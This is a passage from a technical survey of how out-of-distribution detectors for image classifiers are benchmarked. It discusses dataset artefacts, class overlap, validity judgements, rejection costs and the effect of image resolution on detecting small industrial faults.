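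The two methods that change the training do better. LogitNorm trains and tests the classifier with logit vectors scaled to a common length, which makes the classifier less overconfident. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when the input is an outlier.

Outlier exposure succeeds partly because of the choice of training outliers. Their 597 classes don't overlap with those of the test outliers, but they come from ImageNet, as Tiny ImageNet does. With CIFAR-100 as the valid dataset, outlier exposure scores 88.30% on near-OOD images, ahead of every other method, but only 81.41% on far-OOD images, where several methods without training outliers do better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the similarity between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet.

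### Traces of resizing

Outlier datasets with larger pictures must be shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels before a CIFAR-10 classifier can process them, and the several ways of doing this give different results. For example, a row of eight pixels with brightness values 0, 0, 0, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 might be reduced to two pixels. A crude program keeps the first pixel of each group of four, which gives 0 and 200. A program that averages each group gives 50 and 200, which is a softer edge. Over a whole picture, the crude method produces jagged outlines.

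If one program processed the valid images and another processed the outliers, a detector can separate them by their edges, without using any information about the objects. Something similar happened with two popular outlier sets from 2018, resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of LSUN, a dataset of scenes. Zhang and colleagues, citing 2020 work by Tack and colleagues, excluded both sets because obvious artefacts make detection trivial. They also note that another software library for testing detectors still included both sets in 2023.

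High scores on these sets are therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises foreign content. Engineers can make the same mistake when they build their own test. If they photograph good almonds with the camera above the chute but use web pictures of glass and stones, the two groups differ in sharpness, colour and compression. A detector may then score close to 100% and still accept real glass photographed by the production camera.

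### Valid content among the outliers

Contamination distorts the score in the other direction. Tiny ImageNet contains pictures that belong to CIFAR-10 classes. If the test counts these pictures as outliers, a detector that correctly accepts them gets a worse score.

The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate. Suppose a share $c$ of the outliers is really valid content that no detector could distinguish from the valid test images. A perfect detector ranks every true outlier above every valid image, but wins only half of the comparisons that involve a contaminated one. Its AUROC is then

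$$
(1-c)+\frac{c}{2}=1-\frac{c}{2}
$$

Tiny ImageNet's test set has 10,000 images. If the 1,203 overlapping images had not been removed, $c$ would be 12% and a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of 94%. For Places365, where 1,305 of about 36,500 images overlapped, it would reach 98%.

The overlap distorts FPR95 more, especially when FPR95 is defined as the share of valid images rejected. To catch 9,500 of the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures, the perfect detector must flag all 8,797 true outliers and 703 (58%) of the 1,203 pictures with valid content. The same threshold therefore also rejects about 58% of the valid test images.

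In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) used the 10,000 validation images of Tiny ImageNet as outliers for CIFAR-10 without removing the shared classes. With this definition of FPR95, their detectors rejected between 46% and 72% of the valid images, which they attributed to the overlap. The calculation supports this explanation, but their best result, 46%, is below the calculated 58%, so some of the overlapping images must look different from CIFAR-10 images. Their AUROCs of 83% to 89% are also well below the calculated 94%, so the overlap can't be the only problem.

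Contamination and resizing traces can also distort the results together. When a detector flags a resized cat from Tiny ImageNet because of its jagged edges, the test counts this as a success, so that detector scores higher than one that recognises the cat as a valid image. Fixing only one of the two faults can therefore still leave the wrong detector with the higher score.

The best-known corrected outlier set for ImageNet is NINCO, which contains 5,879 images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein selected them by hand in 2023 because earlier outlier sets contained errors. Zhang and colleagues use NINCO as one of two near-OOD datasets in their ImageNet tests. It is much smaller than the other, which has 49,000 images, because selecting images by hand is slow.

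Removing every class whose name appears in both datasets is quicker but unreliable. Recalcati and colleagues gave ImageNet pictures to a classifier trained on the 365 kinds of scene in Places365. They found shared classes that a comparison of names had missed because the spelling or word order differed, or because one name had an underscore in place of a space. In other cases the names did differ, but the classifier's answer was still acceptable. It labelled a picture from the ImageNet class "alp" as a mountain, and one from "mountain tent" as a campsite. Someone tagging holiday photographs would be happy with both labels, but a test that treats all of ImageNet as foreign would count it as an error if the detector accepted either picture.

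### Outliers graded by difficulty

The labels "near" and "far" are only a rough guide to how hard images are to detect. When Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the valid dataset, the near-OOD group consisted of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, while the far-OOD group stayed the same. MSP scored 80.27% on the near-OOD images and 77.76% on the supposedly easier far-OOD ones. With this classifier and MSP, digits, textures and scenes were harder to detect than photographs of unknown objects.

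Recalcati and colleagues separated valid images from outliers by meaning. They kept the scenes of Places365 as valid images and used WordNet, a dictionary that links words by their meanings, to calculate how close each ImageNet class is to one of the 365 scenes. They counted classes above a similarity threshold as valid and the rest as outliers. Depending on the threshold, 56, 90 or 140 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes count as valid.

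They compared these versions with an easy test, in which house numbers from SVHN served as outliers, and with a plain test, in which they removed only the 32 classes common to both datasets. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

| Outliers for Places365 | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 94.79 | 99.02 |
| ImageNet without common classes | 64.40 | 69.79 |
| ImageNet, 56 classes count as valid | 63.99 | 68.91 |
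| ImageNet, 90 classes count as valid | 63.44 | 68.05 |
| ImageNet, 140 classes count as valid | 62.28 | 66.29 |

Replacing the house numbers with ImageNet photographs lowers both detectors' results by about 30 points, although the classifier and the scoring methods stay the same. Counting 140 classes as valid instead of foreign lowers the results by only another two to four points. An engineer who reads that a detector reaches 99% therefore needs to know first which outliers the researchers used. The exact border between valid and foreign classes matters much less in this case.

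A weakness of grading by meaning is that unrelated things can look alike. The scene classifier labelled towers, lighthouses and telescopes as bank vaults, probably because of their round shapes. WordNet also lacks many links between objects and places. The classifier often labelled pictures of dogs "veterinarian's office", whatever the background, perhaps because that class's training images included many pets.

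Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, let the classifier's own mistakes determine the difficulty. Their outliers come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that includes the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes and about 20,000 others. They first removed classes that overlap in meaning, such as "bear", which includes the valid class "brown bear", or that usually share a picture with a valid class, such as "pool table" and "pool ball". From each remaining class with enough pictures they took 200, of which 150 measure the difficulty and 50 serve as test images. In most of their experiments, the difficulty of class $k$ is the average top probability that the classifier gives to the 150 pictures:

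$$
s(k)=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\max_c p_c(x_i)
$$

A high value means the classifier is confident about pictures it can't possibly label correctly. Galil and colleagues sort the classes by this value, form groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes, and pick 11 evenly spaced groups from the easiest to the hardest. They then calculate how well the classifier's confidence separates each group's test images from the valid ones.

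They applied this procedure to 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. All of them performed worse at each harder level, and close to chance at the hardest. This is partly a consequence of the design, since the hardest group contains the 1,000 classes that fool that classifier most. Even so, it shows that an average over all outliers can hide very poor performance on some of them. An extreme case is the viceroy, a butterfly that looks almost exactly like the monarch, which is a valid class. All 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroy pictures as monarchs.

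Most foreign classes appeared at every level of difficulty for at least one classifier, so few classes are hard for every classifier. A fixed set of hard outliers therefore puts some classifiers at a disadvantage. Galil and colleagues show this for ImageNet-O, an older set whose makers picked images that fool MSP on ResNet-50. ResNet-50 did worse on ImageNet-O than all the other networks.

Zhang and colleagues object that grading by the classifier's mistakes makes comparisons unclear, because the hardest group for MSP contains different images from the hardest group for ASH. They also consider the procedure too slow, since it requires scoring nearly all of ImageNet-21k. Their objection is convincing for a public ranking, where every detector should face the same images. But for a manufacturer who has already chosen a classifier and must find apricot kernels among almonds, the result on the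 hardest outliers is more useful than an average that includes glass and cigarette butts, even if no other plant can use the same test.

### Detector scores and classifier accuracy

Most of the detectors in these tests use a classifier's outputs or features, so their scores also depend on how well the classifier was trained. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) tracked this dependence during training. They trained two types of network, VGG16 and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes through the data. They trained each type in three ways: a plain version, one with randomly altered images, and one that also shrank the learning steps over time.

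After every tenth pass they saved the network and tested two detectors on it, with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers. One detector was MSP. The other, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class to the output and gives it more probability when the outputs for an image are unlike those for the training images of the predicted class. At the most accurate stage of each training run, the results in percent were:

| Network and training | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, OpenMax |
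|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, plain | 86.1 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| VGG16, altered images | 91.2 | 84.5 | 85.3 |
| VGG16, altered images and smaller steps | 92.0 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| DenseNet, plain | 89.8 | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| DenseNet, altered images | 93.1 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| DenseNet, altered images and smaller steps | 94.6 | 87.5 | 86.0 |

Across all the saved stages, Henriksson and colleagues found that detection, measured by AUROC, improved almost linearly with accuracy. The table shows an exception, as the third VGG16 network is slightly more accurate than the second but has a lower AUROC with both detectors.

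Henriksson and colleagues also found that the share of missed outliers rose again at the most accurate stages. They suspect that the networks had begun to overfit, adapting to peculiarities of the training images and becoming overconfident about unfamiliar ones. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper probably misstates its measure. It defines the measure as the share of outliers missed when the detector rejects 95% of the valid images, but a detector that missed 55% to 80% of outliers at such a strict threshold could not reach an AUROC above 80%.

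The extended 2022 study by Henriksson and colleagues limits the main finding. They saved four networks at 21 stages each and added SVHN and random noise as outliers, along with a third detector, ODIN, which softens the output probabilities and slightly changes the image before scoring it. The linear trend appeared again for Tiny ImageNet. For SVHN, only the worst scores rose with accuracy, and for noise the results were scattered.

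AUROC also varied among networks whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, by as much as 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and 20 points on SVHN. Badly chosen settings might explain this for OpenMax and ODIN, but MSP has no settings and varied too. On random noise, the most accurate VGG16 network had an AUROC of 33% with MSP and 6% with ODIN, far below chance, because it was more confident about noise than about real photographs. With DenseNet, MSP reached 99% on the same kind of noise.

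The results from ImageNet are similar. Across their 525 classifiers, Galil and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and average detection performance (1 would mean identical rankings). Among the most accurate fifth, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the level of difficulty. Accuracy can therefore help an engineer discard poor classifiers, but it is a weak guide to choosing among good ones.

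The type of network and its training also affect detection. Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers, a newer type of network than ResNet-50. They were more accurate on ImageNet (about 81%, compared with 76%), but detection did not improve noticeably, and ASH and ReAct, the best detectors on ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers. Galil and colleagues, however, found that some transformers were better at detection than every other network they tested, but only after certain kinds of training.

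A published AUROC thus measures a detector together with a particular trained classifier. Two detectors are comparable only if they ran on the same classifier, or on several classifiers trained in the same way. A plant that retrains its classifier should also test the detector again, even if the classifier's accuracy has not changed.

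## Foreign, invalid and misclassified images are different targets

Most detector benchmarks count an image as an outlier if it comes from another dataset. Researchers like this label because they can assign it without looking at the image. The operator of a production line needs to know whether an image is valid input for the classifier and whether the classifier's answer is wrong. Benchmarks use the dataset label as a proxy for both, but in some common cases it is wrong.

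| Image | OOD | Invalid | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of a new class | yes | yes | yes |
| Blurred known part, classified correctly | yes | yes | no |
| Normal part, classified wrongly | no | no | yes |
| Black frame | yes | yes | yes |
| Cat from Tiny ImageNet that a CIFAR-10 classifier labels "cat" | yes | no | no |

Some of these entries depend on how the terms are defined. The blurred part is OOD only if covariate shift counts as OOD, and invalid only if validity depends on how the image was captured as well as on its label. The black frame counts as misclassified here because nothing in the picture supports any label, even if a part was in front of the camera when the lamps failed and the classifier named it correctly by luck.

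The same decision can therefore be right for one target and wrong for another. A detector that rejects the blurred image catches an invalid image but also discards a correct classification. If it accepts the image of the misclassified normal part, it is correct as an outlier detector, but the part still goes into the wrong bin.

### What a perfect outlier detector misses

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a detector by how well it catches the classifier's errors. They define the scope of a classifier $f$ as the set of images to which it gives the correct label $\Omega(x)$:

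$$
\mathcal{D}_f=\{x \mid f(x)=\Omega(x)\}
$$

A perfect detector would accept every image in this set and reject all others. The set changes whenever engineers retrain the classifier, whereas the dataset label does not depend on the classifier.

Guérin and colleagues tested how good a substitute the dataset label is. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in turn as the valid dataset and paired each with nine sets of outliers. Three sets showed new classes. Three contained the valid test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation. The last three came from adversarial attacks, which make small deliberate changes to an image so that the classifier fails. The 27 pairings, each run on a DenseNet and a ResNet, gave 54 tests.

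They first simulated a perfect outlier detector by using the known origin of every image to reject everything from the outlier set and accept everything from the valid test set. Then they counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. In the 18 tests with new classes, the median share caught was below 93%, so in at least half of them it missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed more with altered images and attacks.

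In the tests with new classes, the missed errors are all valid images that the classifier labels wrongly. If the classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of the valid images, and there are $r$ outliers for every valid image, a perfect outlier detector catches this share of the errors:

$$
\frac{r}{r+e}
$$

With equal numbers of outliers and valid images and an error rate of 8%, a perfect outlier detector catches 93% of the errors. But if a sorting line with the same error rate receives one foreign object per 1,000 valid items, the valid items cause 80 errors and the foreign object causes one, so the detector catches about 1% of the errors. The argument of Guérin and colleagues is thus much stronger for production than their own figure suggests. But it treats all errors as equal, and a food producer may well care more about one piece of glass than about 80 almonds in the wrong bin.

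A perfect outlier detector also rejects images that the classifier gets right. This can't happen with new classes, but it happens often with altered images. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images step by step and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34, which was 93.7% on the originals. The last two columns below are calculated from their accuracies, for a detector that rejects all the brightened images and accepts all the originals:

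| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Share of all errors caught | Share of rejected images that had the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 80% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 55% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 38% |

At factor 2, four out of five rejections are unnecessary. Such images may not count as OOD yet, but there is no agreed factor at which they start to. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that even ordinary test images lie outside the region spanned by the training images, so strictly speaking only the training images are in-distribution. They mention a cleaner definition, under which a set of images is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a limit the user chooses. That definition would suit a batch test like the one in the press shop, but it doesn't apply to single images.

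They also compared six real detectors to see whether those that catch outliers best also catch errors best. Five were Mahalanobis, MSP, energy, ReAct with MSP, and ReAct with energy. The sixth, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any image that falls outside them. Statistical comparisons of every pair over the 54 tests gave different results for outliers and errors. For example, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no clear lead in catching outliers. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see for errors.

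This comparison is less convincing than the simulation. The other five detectors used the threshold that best balanced missed images against false alarms, which an engineer can find only with labelled examples of what the detector should reject. Outside-the-Box has no threshold, so its lead may partly reflect how tight its boxes are. But its result isn't the only evidence that a ranking for one target can't simply be reused for the other.

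Guérin and colleagues conclude that detectors should be built without the training images that the network misclassifies. Their ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The features of such images often lie far from the rest of their class, so a box that has to include them becomes much too large. Leaving them out takes almost no extra work and brings a small gain. A simple version of Outside-the-Box then caught 77% of the errors instead of 75%, while the share of its rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%.

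### Wrong labels and changed lighting

A companion study, *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), tested the same two detectors against both targets. The researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-10 to 79% accuracy. Each detector learned what the features of valid images look like, one using features from this classifier and the other using features from an autoencoder. The researchers set strict thresholds, so that each detector rejected 30% of the training images. They then changed the lighting in the 10,000 test images and evaluated the detectors separately on catching misclassified images and on catching changed lighting.

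For wrong labels, they reported three measures, each as a share of all images. Safety gain is the share with a wrong label that the detector rejected, residual hazard the share with a wrong label that it accepted, and availability cost the share with a correct label that it rejected. The last two columns follow from these measures:

| Features | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels rejected |
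|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |
| Classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |

The detector with classifier features rejected correct and wrong labels at the same rate, so it did no better than rejecting images at random. The autoencoder version caught more errors but also rejected nearly half of the correct labels. Guerin and colleagues explain that an autoencoder contains no information about the classifier's predictions.

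When the target was changed lighting, the autoencoder version had a much higher safety gain than the other detector, so it caught more in both evaluations. But an engineer who relied on the lighting test alone would choose the autoencoder without knowing how many correct classifications the plant would lose.

### Human and automated verdicts on validity

Validity is harder to measure than misclassification, because someone has to decide whether an image is still recognisable. Riccio and Tonella had 220 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk do this for images from five test generators, programs that create or alter images until a classifier's output changes. Each generator made 100 images of the digit 5 for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, and four also made 20 pizza images each for ImageNet. Two workers looked at each image and either picked a class or said that it showed none. Riccio and Tonella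 dropped the images on which the two disagreed and compared the workers' answers for the rest with the results of the validators DAIV and SelfOracle.

| Dataset | Agreement of DAIV with people | Agreement of SelfOracle with people |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 67% | 83% |
| SVHN | 70% | 76% |
| ImageNet | 87% | 87% |

Riccio and Tonella report the average, 78%, as a good match, but it doesn't show some serious failures. The ImageNet figure is the highest but the least informative, because both validators accepted all 80 images, including the six that both assessors had called invalid. A program that never rejects anything would have scored the same. The ImageNet training images are so varied that the validators' autoencoders learned to reconstruct almost any image. On SVHN, the two assessors disagreed about 24% to 32% of the images, depending on the generator. The agreement figures exclude these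 images, which are presumably the hardest to judge.

MNIST shows the opposite problem. Its digits all have a completely black background, but two of the generators, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, can change any pixel, so the images they produce often have faint noise in the background. People ignored the noise and read the digit. Of the 99 DLFuzz images that people accepted, SelfOracle accepted all and DAIV rejected 59, because its autoencoder had been trained only on black backgrounds.

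Both validators misjudged most of the DeepXplore images. People judged 75 of the images valid, but DAIV rejected 65 of those and SelfOracle rejected 60. People judged another 18 invalid, and both validators accepted all 18. DeepXplore's lighting changes had turned some digits almost completely white or black, so the 18 may have passed for the same reason a black frame can get past an autoencoder.

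The same study shows that misclassification can also be hard to measure. A generator alters an image with a known label, and the altered image is assumed to keep that label. On SVHN, the label was still correct for only 38% of the valid images on average, and for only 9% of those from a generator called Sinvad. For example, one of Sinvad's altered fives looked like a 1 to the assessors. If a classifier labels that image as a 1, an automatic test counts the correct answer as an error.

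### Two density models, two verdicts

Automated validators can also disagree, even when they do equally well on a benchmark. Dola and colleagues used their VAE and then PixelCNN++ to filter images from DLFuzz and two other generators. For each dataset below, the first two rows show the models' results on the benchmark images used to set their thresholds, and the third row shows their results on the DLFuzz images.

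| Images | VAE | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, wrongly rejected | 0.3% | 0.14% |
| Clothing, wrongly accepted | 1.42% | 0.56% |
| Digits altered by DLFuzz, rejected | under 1% to 46% | 100% |
| SVHN house numbers, wrongly rejected | 2.4% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 images, wrongly accepted | 6.19% | 10.66% |
| House numbers altered by DLFuzz, rejected | 9% to 20% | over 60% |

The ranges arise because DLFuzz made different images for each of four classifiers. For one MNIST classifier, the VAE labelled almost all of the images valid, while PixelCNN++ labelled all of them invalid. The first two rows don't predict this disagreement. Telling a digit from a shirt is so easy that both models succeed, and their success is little help in predicting how either will label a digit with a noisy background.

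Riccio and Tonella's assessors judged every DLFuzz digit they agreed on to be valid, which suggests that PixelCNN++ was far too strict. The comparison is rough because the two studies generated their images separately. PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from the ones before it, so faint noise across a black background probably lowers the density at hundreds of points at once.

The choice of model affects any count of invalid images. Dola and colleagues report that 42% of the generated images were invalid on average, but that figure is for the VAE, and they note that it depends on the model. Both models rejected every image from the third generator, DeepConcolic, so the choice of model matters most for images that are only slightly unusual.

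### Human labels for an industrial and a public dataset

One remedy for unreliable automated verdicts is to ask people about the doubtful images. HiL-TV, a program by Ghobari and colleagues that compares altered pictures with their originals, does this in a loop. People first label some of the pairs, and the program trains a classifier on them. It then accepts the classifier's verdict on every remaining pair where the confidence exceeds a limit. When no confident verdicts are left, a person labels a few randomly chosen pairs from the rest, and the program retrains the classifier and applies it to the remaining pairs.

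Ghobari and colleagues tested the loop on the pictures of power-grid facilities and on altered CIFAR-10 images. They treated human labels as always correct, so all the errors must come from the program's own verdicts. The last two rows are calculated on that assumption.

| | Power-grid pictures | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 512 × 320 | 32 × 32 |
| Pairs | 6,493 | 1,574 |
| Valid pairs | 54.2% | 80.7% |
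| Pairs people must label for 96% accuracy | 19.5% | 48.8% |
| Pairs people must label for 99% accuracy | 43.0% | 82.1% |
| Program's own error rate at 96% accuracy | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Program's own error rate at 99% accuracy | 1.8% | 5.6% |

The public benchmark, CIFAR-10, was harder than the power-grid pictures, though an engineer might fear the opposite. Reaching 99% accuracy on it requires people to do four-fifths of the work. Labelling every pair "valid" would already give an accuracy of 80.7% on CIFAR-10, but only 54.2% on the power-grid pictures.

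The average accuracy of 97% comes from a separate comparison, in which people labelled 25%, 50% or 75% of the pairs. Ghobari and colleagues also tested two methods that each use a single similarity measure. The first uses visual information fidelity, which estimates how much of the original image's visual information remains in the altered one. The second uses the reconstruction error of a VAE, like the validators in Riccio and Tonella's study. Without the loop, combining all 13 measures improved average accuracy by 4.6% over the first method and 15% over the second. Adding the loop improved it by another 7.5%.

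The individual measures also behaved differently on the two datasets. On the power-grid pictures, the similarity of features from a pretrained network had a correlation of 0.78 with the human verdicts, and visual information fidelity had 0.70. On CIFAR-10, no measure had a correlation stronger than 0.28 in either direction. The VAE's reconstruction error had almost no correlation with the verdicts on either dataset (0.02 and −0.09). Ghobari and colleagues attribute its poor performance on the power-grid pictures to a network design that they had not adapted to those pictures, so a better-tuned VAE might perform better.

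They attribute the higher correlations on the power-grid pictures to the higher resolution. That is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of resolution, because the two datasets also used different kinds of alteration and different definitions of "valid". For the power-grid pictures, two trained labellers looked for distortions and invented objects, and company experts then checked that a cracked insulator was still visibly cracked and that no new defect had appeared. For CIFAR-10, people saw each image for at most 200 milliseconds and said whether it showed a car, and a pair was valid if the answer matched the original's label. Such a quick look produces noisier labels, and a picture can lose a lot of detail and still show a car.

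### When rejecting unfamiliar images is prudent

One can accept all these results and still want to reject unfamiliar images, even those that the classifier labels correctly. The main reason, given by Dola and colleagues, is that nobody can guarantee a classifier's accuracy outside the distribution of its training images, and a low density suggests that it saw few similar examples. A correct label on such an image may be luck. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe the same rationale, that networks tend to do well on data like their training data and worse elsewhere. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that a detector should also notice changes in the surroundings, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse where a robot is working. As in the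 press shop, such an alarm is useful even while the labels are correct.

Whether the rejection pays depends on costs. Suppose the classifier has accuracy $q$ on a certain kind of image, a wrong label costs $C_{\text{error}}$ and a rejection costs $C_{\text{reject}}$. Rejecting all images of that kind is cheaper than accepting them if

$$
(1-q)\,C_{\text{error}}>C_{\text{reject}}
$$

For a new class, the classifier's accuracy $q$ is 0, so rejection is worthwhile whenever an error costs more than a rejection. For the CIFAR-10 images at brightness factor 2, $q$ is 80.4%, so rejection is worthwhile only if an error costs at least 5.1 times as much as a rejection. At normal brightness, the classifier is wrong on 6.3% of the images, so if an error costs more than about 16 times as much as a rejection, rejecting everything would be cheaper. Rejecting only the brightened images is the best policy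 between these two limits. At factor 4, the lower limit falls to 1.6, and rejecting the brightened images is right in almost every case.

Often nobody has measured $q$ for the unfamiliar images. Rejecting them as a precaution is then reasonable as long as a rejection does little harm and leads to a safe state, as when an almond-processing line discards one almond.

Guerin and colleagues describe two systems in which rejecting an image is disruptive and unsafe. In the first, a simulated car brakes for pedestrians, and a detector stops the car whenever an image looks faulty or the detected objects are inconsistent from one frame to the next. Measured image by image, the detector caught about three-quarters of the errors and rejected a correct result in only 6.5% of the images. Over whole journeys, it prevented half of the accidents but reduced the car's driving time by 80%, because a single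 alarm ended the journey. Journeys had up to 220 frames, and even if the false-alarm rate were 1% per frame and false alarms were independent, only 11% of 220-frame journeys would finish.

The second system picks an emergency landing place for a drone that has lost its position. If the detector rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is, possibly onto a road. Rejecting a safe landing place can therefore put people in danger, and in some cases the drone was safer without the detector.

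## What 32-by-32-pixel images leave untested

A detector can only react to a fault that is still present when the image reaches the network. A CIFAR-10 image consists of only 3,072 numbers, too few to show most small faults. Jin and colleagues fed their press-shop classifier colour images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which have 3,145,728 numbers, or 1,024 times as many. Most of the additional numbers describe fine detail. If a car four metres long fills a CIFAR-10 image from edge to edge, each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres of it, so a scratch in the paint would not be visible.

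### One scratch at several image sizes

"Resolution" can refer to the camera, the file or the network. Sensor resolution is the length on the object that one camera pixel covers. Stored resolution is the size of the saved image in pixels. Network resolution is the size of the image that the classifier and the detector receive. A detector's score depends on network resolution.

The three can differ widely, as in ICONIC-444. One pixel of the camera that Krumpl and colleagues used covers 56 micrometres. They saved each item as a square picture between 256 and 1,024 pixels wide, depending on how large the items of its class can be. Before testing the detectors, they resized every picture to 256 pixels and kept only the central 224. The table follows a scratch 0.5 mm wide on an item saved at 1,024 pixels, a picture that covers 57 mm:

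| Image | Length covered by one pixel | Width of the scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Saved at 1,024 pixels | 0.056 mm | 8.9 pixels |
| Resized to 256, then cropped to 224 | 0.22 mm | 2.2 pixels |
| Resized directly to 224 | 0.26 mm | 2.0 pixels |
| Resized to 32 | 1.8 mm | 0.3 pixels |

An item saved at 256 pixels is not shrunk, so a nine-pixel-wide scratch on it stays nine pixels wide. ICONIC-444 therefore tests detectors on its smallest items at full sensor resolution and on its largest at a quarter of that resolution. Enlarging an image does not restore lost detail. A CIFAR-10 image resized to 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, all calculated from the original 3,072.

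At 32 pixels, anything on the large item that is narrower than 1.8 mm is smaller than a pixel, so hairline cracks, small chips and specks of foreign material are lost. A scratched part is an invalid input only if the classifier has no class for it, but a metal splinter stuck to an almond is lost in the same way. So are slight capture faults. A blur that spreads each point over ten camera pixels shrinks to a third of a pixel. The one-pixel-wide stripe that a failed element of a line-scan camera leaves along the whole image shrinks to a thirty-second of a pixel. A CIFAR-sized test cannot contain such inputs, so a high score on it is no evidence that a detector would catch them.

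### Averaging, pooling and cropping

Small faults can disappear at several steps before the score is computed, starting with resizing. A program that shrinks an image from 1,024 to 32 pixels by averaging replaces each block of 32 by 32 pixels with one pixel. Suppose the scratch is 40 brightness levels darker than the metal, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If it runs straight down one column of blocks, it fills 28% of each and darkens the new pixels by 11 levels. An equally dark spot 0.5 mm square fills only 8% of one block and darkens one pixel by 3 levels, which the normal variation of the metal can easily hide. Averaging also removes fine texture, so the grain of a wood pellet becomes an even brown.

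Averaging also hides noise. Jin and colleagues simulated a noisy sensor by randomly changing pixel values by up to 20 levels. If the errors are independent, averaging 1,024 of them leaves a typical error of about 0.4 levels, which mostly vanishes when the program rounds to whole levels. Their batch test caught this fault in full-size images, but almost none of the noise would remain at 32 by 32 pixels.

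A fault that is still visible after resizing can be averaged out inside the network. ResNet18 turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 7-by-7 grid with 512 features at each position. Global average pooling then averages each feature over the 49 positions to produce the feature vector $z$. If a speck of foreign material changes a feature by 10 at one position, the pooled feature changes by only 10/49, or about 0.2. MSP, energy, Mahalanobis, KNN and ViM usually use $z$ or the logits calculated from it.

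Figueira, D'Amicantonio and Bondarau (2026), in *RADIOlogy*, describe a similar weakness in CLIP, a widely used network that matches images with text: small local anomalies hardly affect its summary of the whole image. Programs built to find defective products often avoid this problem by scoring each position separately. PatchCore, for example, compares the features at every position with stored features from good parts, and the highest score can then serve as the score for the whole image. CIFAR-10 is a weak test of dilution by pooling because its outliers are pictures of a foreign object or scene, which usually affects many positions.

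Cropping can remove a fault. The central 224 by 224 pixels of a 256-pixel image make up 77% of its area, and a defect in the remaining 23% does not affect the score. On a sorting line, this margin may show only the backdrop, but a pressed part can fill the whole frame. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* warns that centre cropping can also make a detector look better than it is, because it removes areas that would have caused false alarms. Its experiments therefore use the whole image.

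### Traces of resizing and compression

Resizing can also add artifacts to an image, as with the resized outlier sets from 2018. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) directly measures this effect. Its detector, DiffPath, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, that worked on images of 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers had to enlarge CIFAR-10 pictures, which blurs them, and shrink the celebrity portraits in the CelebA dataset, which does not blur them.

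With CIFAR-10 as the valid dataset and the portraits as outliers, DiffPath reached an AUROC of 99.9%. When the researchers first shrank the portraits to 32 pixels and then enlarged both datasets in the same way, the AUROC fell to 50.2%, which is chance. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, both with 32-pixel images, it was 85.6% either way. Shrinking the portraits also removed detail, but this alone does not explain the fall, since a face is still recognisable at 32 pixels. With a diffusion model trained on portraits, the same method reached 89.7% under equal resizing. The original 99.9% must have come largely from the blur in the enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

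JPEG compression can also leave traces that a detector picks up. The format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off fine detail within each, which can leave faint edges between blocks. If only the outliers are JPEG files, a detector can use these edges to separate them from the valid images. When a 1,024-pixel photograph is shrunk to 32 pixels, each block becomes a quarter of a pixel wide, so a test on the small images would not reveal that the detector relies on compression at full size.

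A detector can therefore score higher on larger images without getting any better at recognising content. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) shows how this could happen with networks trained to tell real medical images from generated ones. Accuracy was comparatively low at 32 pixels, slightly better at 64 and very high at 128. The researchers think the networks probably recognised fine artefacts from the generator. The generator also had more trouble with fine detail in larger images, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of image size.

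### Experiments that vary the image size

To isolate the effect of resolution, an experiment has to keep the images and the detectors the same and change only the size. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* includes such an experiment with eight defect detectors and twelve kinds of industrial product from three datasets. The detectors learn what good parts look like and flag whatever differs. The average AUROCs, in percent, were:

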